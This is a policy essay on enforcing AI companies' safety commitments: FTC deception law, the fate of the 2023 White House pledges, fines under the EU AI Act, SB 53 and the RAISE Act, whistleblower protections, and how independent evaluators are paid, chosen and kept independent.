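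Under US deception law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company's public statement if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. "We run an insider threat programme" is a statement of present fact, so it is deceptive if no programme exists. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is much harder to challenge, because the company can say it is still working on it.

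The commission's powers can also take effect slowly. In 2011 Google settled a complaint that it had broken its privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network. The settlement carried no large penalty, but it barred further misrepresentations. A year later Google paid $22.5 million over a statement about tracking cookies that, according to the commission, violated the settlement.

Investors can also sue over misleading statements, which matters more as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is doing. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed its registration statement with the US securities regulator.

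### The 2023 commitments after the change of administration

The November 2024 election tested the White House commitments, because the administration that had collected them lost power. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories before the inauguration whether they would keep to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article gives no answer from the other seven.

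Silence didn't necessarily mean a company had stopped acting on its commitments. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked signatories for progress statements at about the same time. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon eight days after the inauguration that the company was still investing in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Google replied three days before the inauguration, going through the commitments by number. On the third, it described its security framework and an industry coalition but did not describe an insider threat programme.

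Experts who spoke to FedScoop expected less federal pressure on companies to report progress, but one, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, thought companies were unlikely to stop most of the work. Wang and colleagues' scores can't be used to test either prediction, because their evidence stops at the end of 2024. Testing the predictions would be hard anyway, because companies had their own reasons to do much of what they had promised.

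The pledge never said how a company could leave it or who should keep track. A future one could fix that in a few lines:

Each January, the company must state publicly whether it still accepts each commitment and link to evidence of what it did in the past year. It must give 90 days' public notice before withdrawing from a commitment. An independent body must keep the list of signatories and mark any company that misses its January statement.

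A company could still abandon its commitments, but it would have to do so openly. The list should be kept outside government because a new administration may have no interest in its predecessor's promises.

### Fines under the binding rules

The binding rules set very different maximum fines.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
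| Powers available from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's fine of 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. California's $1 million fine is about 17 hours' revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, which only just counts as large, and about ten minutes' revenue for one with $50 billion. A company deciding whether to comply will also consider the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 20%, the expected fine for the $50 billion company is $200,000 in California and $300 million in the EU. Fines for several violations could add up, but at these amounts the American laws probably deter companies more through bad publicity than through fines.

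Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalised for missing reports, for false statements and for failing to follow its own safety framework. The last of these matters more than the size of the fine because it gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

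As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have announced a fine or a lawsuit against a frontier developer under these rules. The Commission has had its powers for only four months and may settle problems privately, so the lack of announced cases is weak evidence of how well companies comply.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems that outside readers can't see and auditors may miss, such as security alerts that nobody reads. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish or silence them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal,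 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief their directors every quarter. But an engineer who works on something unrelated and discovers a problem by chance is not covered by these protections and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

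The EU protects more whistleblowers. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 and covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office also takes anonymous tips directly.

### Who pays, chooses and publishes

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic's agreements with METR and the consulting firm Accenture follow from this proposal. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement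 that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator can still hope for further work from the company.

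An evaluator can have social as well as financial ties to the companies it evaluates. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticism is evidence that it is not too friendly, but it doesn't resolve the concern about authority, since a company can end a voluntary agreement with an evaluator in a way that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

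How a reviewer is chosen matters as much as the fee. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. A reviewer chosen by such a trust would owe less to the managers whose work it judges, although the trust is still part of the company's governance.

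The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes taking both decisions away from the companies, at least for the federal review under Executive Order 14409. The head of the NSA currently sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres work under long-term government contracts that restrict other business, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

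The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. A more serious weakness is that the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the assessors would depend on the same department as the official whose decisions they check. Their work would also concern a classified benchmark, so the public might learn no more than it does now.

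In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks Congress to make such checks compulsory. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules or regulators that end up serving the industry they are meant to control.

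There is something to this objection. A team of resident evaluators costs a small developer a far larger share of its budget than it costs Anthropic. An earlier draft bill from the company, which leaked, would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz didn't consider it clearly better than no bill at all. But a power to stop Anthropic's own training would be a strange prize for Anthropic to seek, and lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California and New York do for their heaviest duties. The risk of capture depends more on who pays the evaluators and who controls what they publish. A drafter could settle both in the law:

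Each large developer must pay a yearly levy, proportional to its revenue, into a fund run by the regulator. The regulator must assign an evaluator to each developer and replace that evaluator at least every three years. The evaluator must publish its findings within 60 days of finishing an assessment. A developer may ask the regulator to redact a passage but may not redact it itself. The evaluator may always state whether the redacted material changed its conclusions.

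Replacing evaluators every three years limits their friendships with company staff but also loses some of what they have learned about the company. The levy makes the evaluator independent only of the developer. A regulator under political pressure, as critics fear CAISSI is, could assign lenient evaluators or approve every redaction. The law would therefore also have to protect the regulator's budget and its right to publish.
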